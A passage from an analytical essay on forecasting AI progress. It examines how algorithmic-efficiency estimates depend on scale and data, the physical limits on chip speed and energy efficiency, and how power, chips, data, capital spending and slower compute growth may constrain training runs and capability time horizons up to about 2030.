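Using a single yearly multiplier means assuming that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing modern components from a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the full set of improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for other innovations and better data, the total was about 76, compared with 22,000 in the 2024 study.

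They then trained models of increasing size. For a loose target the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, but for a stricter one it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, gave the following:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7 |
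| Everything else they studied | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two rows depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the logarithm of the total. The total averages a factor of 2.1 a year from 2012 to 2023.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might do better with more careful tuning. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer at only 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. But their equation gives every design the same exponents, so it can hardly capture a gain that grows with scale. They had tested versions with changing exponents, which predicted the data almost as well, and they warned that their extrapolation neglected scale. They also calculated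 that the better division of compute reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the size of GPT-2 and 4 at the size of PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

If most gains depend on scale, the growth rate of efficiency depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about 2 relative to an ordinary transformer. The 63 per cent growth comes entirely from physical compute growing 4.1-fold a year.

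This makes it a poor choice to treat efficiency as a separate factor in a forecast. In the same example, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows roughly as the 0.35th power of compute, so fivefold growth in compute raises efficiency 1.75-fold and effective compute 8.7-fold. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.4-fold a year, efficiency would rise 1.12-fold and effective compute 1.6-fold. A forecaster who treated a threefold efficiency gain as independent of compute would still expect effective compute to grow 4.2-fold.

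### Better data and double counting

None of these regressions can distinguish a better algorithm from better training data. Ho and colleagues cite a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that had a perplexity (e to the power of the loss) of 8.27 on Wikipedia text. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing the total amount of data, lowered the perplexity to 5.59. By their estimates, a year of progress reduces perplexity by about 10 per cent, so this change of data would look like almost four years of better algorithms. The added text is especially helpful on this test because the test consists of Wikipedia articles. Ho and colleagues expect the problem to affect only a few of their models.

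On more general tests, the effect is smaller but still large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while the new dataset it introduced had a claimed tenfold gain. Epoch AI now thinks that most of the measured progress might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer.

The distinction affects forecasts because producing good data can require compute. A developer may use a large model to write or select the training text for a smaller one. If this takes as much compute as the training run, the true saving is half what the run's FLOP count alone suggests. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models known to have learned from a larger model's outputs, but developers often don't disclose such training.

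Gains from low-precision arithmetic can be counted twice. The accounting identity already includes the speedup from a faster number format in physical compute, but someone who measures efficiency in chip-hours or dollars would also count it as an efficiency gain. If the format doubles training speed with no loss of quality, multiplying the two gives a fourfold gain, although the actual gain is twofold.

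Estimates in FLOP avoid this double counting if the FLOP counts are right. But if outsiders assume BF16 for a run that used FP8, they may underestimate its compute by half, and a regression will attribute the difference to better methods. Combining that regression with a chip trend that includes FP8 will then count the switch from BF16 to FP8 twice. The net gain from FP4 could be counted twice in the same way.

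### Where the exponential comes from

The time terms in the 2024 equation, e^(−at) and e^(−bt), make efficiency grow exponentially whatever the data look like. The regression estimates the rate of growth and does not test whether the rate was constant. Imagine a ten-year record in which methods improved only once, by a factor of 352, halfway through. If the observations are evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency has a slope of

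1.5 × ln 352 / 10 = 0.88 a year

which means a halving time of 9.5 months, well inside the interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The line explains 75 per cent of the variance. Extending it would predict a further 2.4-fold gain every year, although the record contains a single invention.

Compute and time are also closely correlated in these data, because the compute of leading models grew exponentially. A gain that depends on scale therefore looks like a gain that depends on the date. Wright's law is similarly hard to distinguish from Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this correlation might reduce the total gain by about a factor of ten. Over ten years, that would lower the yearly factor from 2.7 to about 2.1.

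Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate of progress by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and they describe the test as underpowered. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, in simulated data with no acceleration, their method wrongly detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average.

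Forecasting later models is a more demanding test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of language models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the boundary of performance, meaning the best scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-curve to earlier generations and checked it against later ones. The boundary hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept advancing in mathematical reasoning. If the compute needed for every kind of task had been falling severalfold each year, later models should have exceeded the earlier boundary on all six benchmarks, except where scores were already close to the maximum. A yearly multiplier from a combined index may therefore average some abilities that improve quickly at fixed compute with others that barely improve.

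## Engineering and economic estimates of the limits

A forecaster can calculate a ceiling from the physical and economic limits on growth, such as how small a transistor can get or how much electricity a data centre's operator can buy, instead of fitting one to past growth. This works even when the data show no slowdown. But the forecaster has to know which limit will be reached first, and the ceiling usually applies only to the present technology.

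### Smaller transistors and more cores

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu made such a calculation for graphics chips in 2022, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They fitted a model to 1,948 chips released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) explain 95 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of speed.

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.067 + 0.919 · log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 · log₁₀(size in nanometres)

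For 10,000 cores and a size of 7 nanometres, the formula gives roughly 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in FP32 without tensor cores. The 7-nanometre figure is the manufacturer's name for the process and only approximates the real dimensions.

The number of cores had doubled every 2.7 years and transistor size had halved every 4.8 years. Together these trends double the speed every 2.4 years, with cores contributing four-fifths of the growth. That share understates the role of miniaturisation, because extra cores need extra transistors.

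Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then added two limits, one on transistor size and one on the number of transistors per core. They set a hard boundary at 0.7 nanometres, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, but their median estimate for where shrinking stops was 1.5 nanometres. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors in each, but some cores in the data already had as few as 600,000. In their model, speed therefore grows more slowly after the first limit and stops growing at the second. For the fastest chips, the median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. The maximum speed is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and chips reach it between 2027 and 2035.

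Chips entered this range almost immediately. Epoch AI lists the BR100, made by the Chinese company Biren, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in August 2022, and AMD's MI300X at 1.6 × 10¹⁴ in December 2023. The lowest ceilings in the forecast were therefore wrong from the start. No chip on the list up to late 2025 is faster than the BR100, so none has exceeded the forecast's higher ceilings.

The FP32 speed of NVIDIA's top chips seems to have levelled off early. It rose only 19 per cent between the H100 of 2022 and Blackwell Ultra in 2025, whereas the model's trend for top chips would have more than doubled it. But FP16 speed on tensor cores more than doubled, so the forecast could come true for FP32 while chips kept getting faster at the arithmetic that AI uses.

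Cost may end miniaturisation before physical limits do. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, transistor density is still growing exponentially if cost is ignored, but density at the best available price stagnated more than a decade ago.

### The energy of one operation

The limit on energy efficiency is further away. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy that a 4-bit operation could use on a chip of the present type (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all processors). They added the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

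E = Q · N + C · L · N · V²

| Quantity | Range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| N, transistors switched, or wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| L, average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

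Thermodynamics sets a minimum for Q of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but reliable switching takes at least ten times as much. With each value at the midpoint of its range, transistors and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Drawing the values at random from their ranges gives a lower geometric mean, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because one of the two losses is usually much larger than at the midpoint and makes up most of the total. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

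To compare this with the H100, the paper assumes that an FP16 operation takes 16 times the energy of an FP4 operation, because a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of its bit width. The limit is then about 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the limit in about 21 years, in the early 2040s. One standard deviation either way gives a range of 14 to 27 years.

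Real chips don't follow the square rule closely, so the B300's estimated room for improvement depends on the number format used to measure its efficiency. The remaining factor is about 140 for FP16 and about 370 for FP4. The estimate excludes reversible logic, which would recover energy instead of losing it as heat, and chips that calculate inside their memory.

Energy is now a small part of the cost of computing. Running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price in 2023. If chips became much cheaper, electricity would set a minimum cost for each operation.

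### Power, chips, data and delay up to 2030

Over the next few years, the supply of chips and electricity matters more than these physical limits. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Expected supply for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
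| Power at several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size implied by fourfold yearly growth, would probably be feasible. It expected power to run short first, then chips. It did not forecast whether anyone would pay for such a run.

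Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, FP8 to halve the power needed again, and training to take three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

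In 2026 the largest data centres are approaching 1 gigawatt. Reaching 6 gigawatts by late 2030 would require growth of about 1.6-fold a year, less than the 1.95-fold that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading clusters. They projected a system in June 2030 with 2 million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

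Grid connections could still cause delays. In 2024, new American power plants waited an average of five years for a connection, and transmission lines typically took about ten years to build. At those speeds, a plant that joins the queue in late 2026 would be connected too late for a training run in 2030, so developers would need existing plants or generators on site. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies had delivered data-centre capacity late, though that doesn't show whether grid connections were the cause.

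For chips, Epoch AI expected the bottlenecks to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output up to 2026. Epoch AI estimated that chip production could grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year and each chip's speed by 44 per cent, so the computing power produced could grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6-fold growth in total capacity in a recent year. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, but shortages of it have not yet pushed growth below the forecast range.

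The data estimate started from about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text on the indexed web, compared with 15 trillion in the largest known training sets of 2024. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, from 2026, used 25 trillion tokens, about 5% of the web total. Since developers usually increase data and parameters together, 30 times the data used in 2024 would allow about 900 times the compute. Images and video would add more. Developers can also generate text with AI models, which by Epoch AI's rough estimate would double the compute needed. The growing use of reinforcement learning also reduces the dependence on web text.

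Communication delay matters because training adjusts the weights after each batch of text, and the next batch has to wait for that update. Larger batches help only up to a point. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) is less optimistic than the August forecast. It finds that moving data between chips limits training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although much larger batches might avoid this. That is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute grows four- or fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would reach that size in late 2027 or early 2028.

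So far, the forecast of fourfold yearly growth has held up. From 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024, it implied 2 × 10²⁶ a year later, and Grok 4 used two and a half times that. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take only threefold yearly growth from Grok 4.

### Capital spending and the size of the economy

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Together they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the full year, mostly on data centres and chips.

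A simple calculation shows that this growth can't continue for long. Assume spending of $730 billion in 2026, growth of 84 per cent a year, and US output of $32 trillion that grows by 5 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation:

| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 730 | 2.3% |
| 2027 | 1,340 | 4.0% |
| 2028 | 2,470 | 7.0% |
| 2029 | 4,550 | 12% |
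| 2030 | 8,370 | 22% |
| 2031 | 15,400 | 38% |
| 2032 | 28,300 | 66% |
| 2033 | 52,100 | 116% |

If spending kept growing at 84 per cent a year, it would pass 10 per cent of US output in 2029 and exceed all of it in 2033. The growth rate must therefore fall, but the calculation does not show when. Growth could stop next year, or continue at the same rate until 2029 and then stop. Total US output is not a strict limit either, because these companies also earn, borrow and build abroad.

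Large technology companies already show signs of financial strain. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of −$45 billion in the third quarter, compared with $36 billion a year before. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months.

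Nevertheless, companies plan to spend more. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive expects "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America estimates the large data-centre companies will spend up to $1,163 billion that year. If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending growth would slow to 59 per cent. At that rate, spending would pass 10 per cent of US output in 2030 and 100 per cent in 2036, so a much lower growth rate delays the limit by only a few years.

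Longer project lead times may also slow growth, though they don't create a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to expand in steps of about tenfold and decide after each whether to continue. Developers once rented the computers they needed, but the next steps require new data centres and chip factories. Compute grows fivefold a year if each tenfold step takes 17 months, 3.2-fold if it takes two years, and 2.2-fold if it takes three.

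The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

### Capabilities under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

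Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The second equation makes efficiency depend on experiments, and a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find. Over time, efficiency comes to grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If Y is proportional to the γ-th power of effective compute, and C and E both grow at rate g, then

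growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With compute growing fourfold a year, these values give a time horizon that doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.43-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 26 months.

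The estimate of γ comes from comparing large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with compute, and a single slope explains 91 per cent of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Most of these horizons are estimated from benchmark scores. The trend also levels off somewhat at the top of the range, and including this in the model makes the delays longer.

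The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The 50 per cent horizon then reaches a month of work in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 per cent horizon reaches a month seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80 per cent because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The time horizon has since grown faster than expected. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Even with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2028, before the projected slowdown has much effect. The slowdown could still delay later milestones by years.

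This faster growth also weakens the case for the model. Compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so these trends alone could not establish that one caused the other. After 2024 the time horizon began growing faster, but the known growth in training compute did not speed up, which the simple proportional rule does not explain. Reinforcement learning may be the reason.

### Could AI research make up for slower compute growth?

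The model's second equation leaves out researchers, which rules out what its authors call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more hardware. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and cite Tom Davidson's 2025 essay on whether a shortage of compute would prevent such a singularity. If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers might keep growing rapidly even after growth in compute slows.

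In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, to the model:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) · ((1 − α) · growth rate of E + α · growth rate of L)

With the assumed α of 0.67, labour contributes twice as much as experiments when both grow at the same rate. Even so, human hiring would offset little of a slowdown in compute growth. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

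AI systems that do research could make a larger difference because better methods would increase their number or skill. Suppose compute is constant and research labour L grows as the φ-th power of efficiency A. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then raises research labour by φ per cent, which in turn raises efficiency by 0.95 · 0.67 · φ, or 0.64φ, per cent. Progress speeds up if this is more than 1, which requires φ above 1.57. If better methods only allow the same chips to run proportionally more AI researchers, φ is 1 and progress slows down. If they also make each researcher more capable, φ could be high enough for progress to accelerate, but φ is hard to measure.

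The formula also assumes that labour can replace experiments without limit, which is doubtful if researchers can discover the most valuable methods only through large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains they studied grew with scale, so AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute might improve methods much more slowly than past rates suggest. METR's report on Anthropic, by contrast, attributed most of a recent acceleration to the use of AI in research. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time, so the report does not show that AI research could replace compute growth.

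### How calculated ceilings have fared

Hardware has also exceeded calculated ceilings. Ho and colleagues' energy paper cites a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could reach at most around 10 billion 64-bit FLOP/s per watt. The H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s at 700 watts, or almost 50 billion per watt. Because the estimate had no error range and applied only to 2005 technology, it is hard to tell whether it was wrong or the technology had changed too much for it to apply.

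Engineers in the early 2000s also expected leakage current to dominate processors' power consumption by the end of the decade. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, later reduced leakage by orders of magnitude, and in one 2014 measurement it accounted for less than 2 per cent of a processor's energy use. The heat limit on clock speed, by contrast, has lasted for twenty years.

Fitted ceilings have a worse record when growth is still far from complete. The ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' logistic curve failed within weeks, and the American population eventually passed the ceiling that Pearl and Reed had fitted. The calculated limits for AI have done better so far, partly because their ranges are so wide and most of them concern 2030 or later. The range for chip speed spans a factor of 10, and the range for power at several sites spans a factor of more than 20.

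A calculated ceiling has the advantage of explicit assumptions, so a forecaster can see which development would raise it. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu listed stacked chips among the things their model left out. About a year later AMD released the MI300X, which stacks processor dies on top of other dies. A curve fitted to the speeds of earlier chips would also have been based on the old technology, but that assumption would have been implicit.
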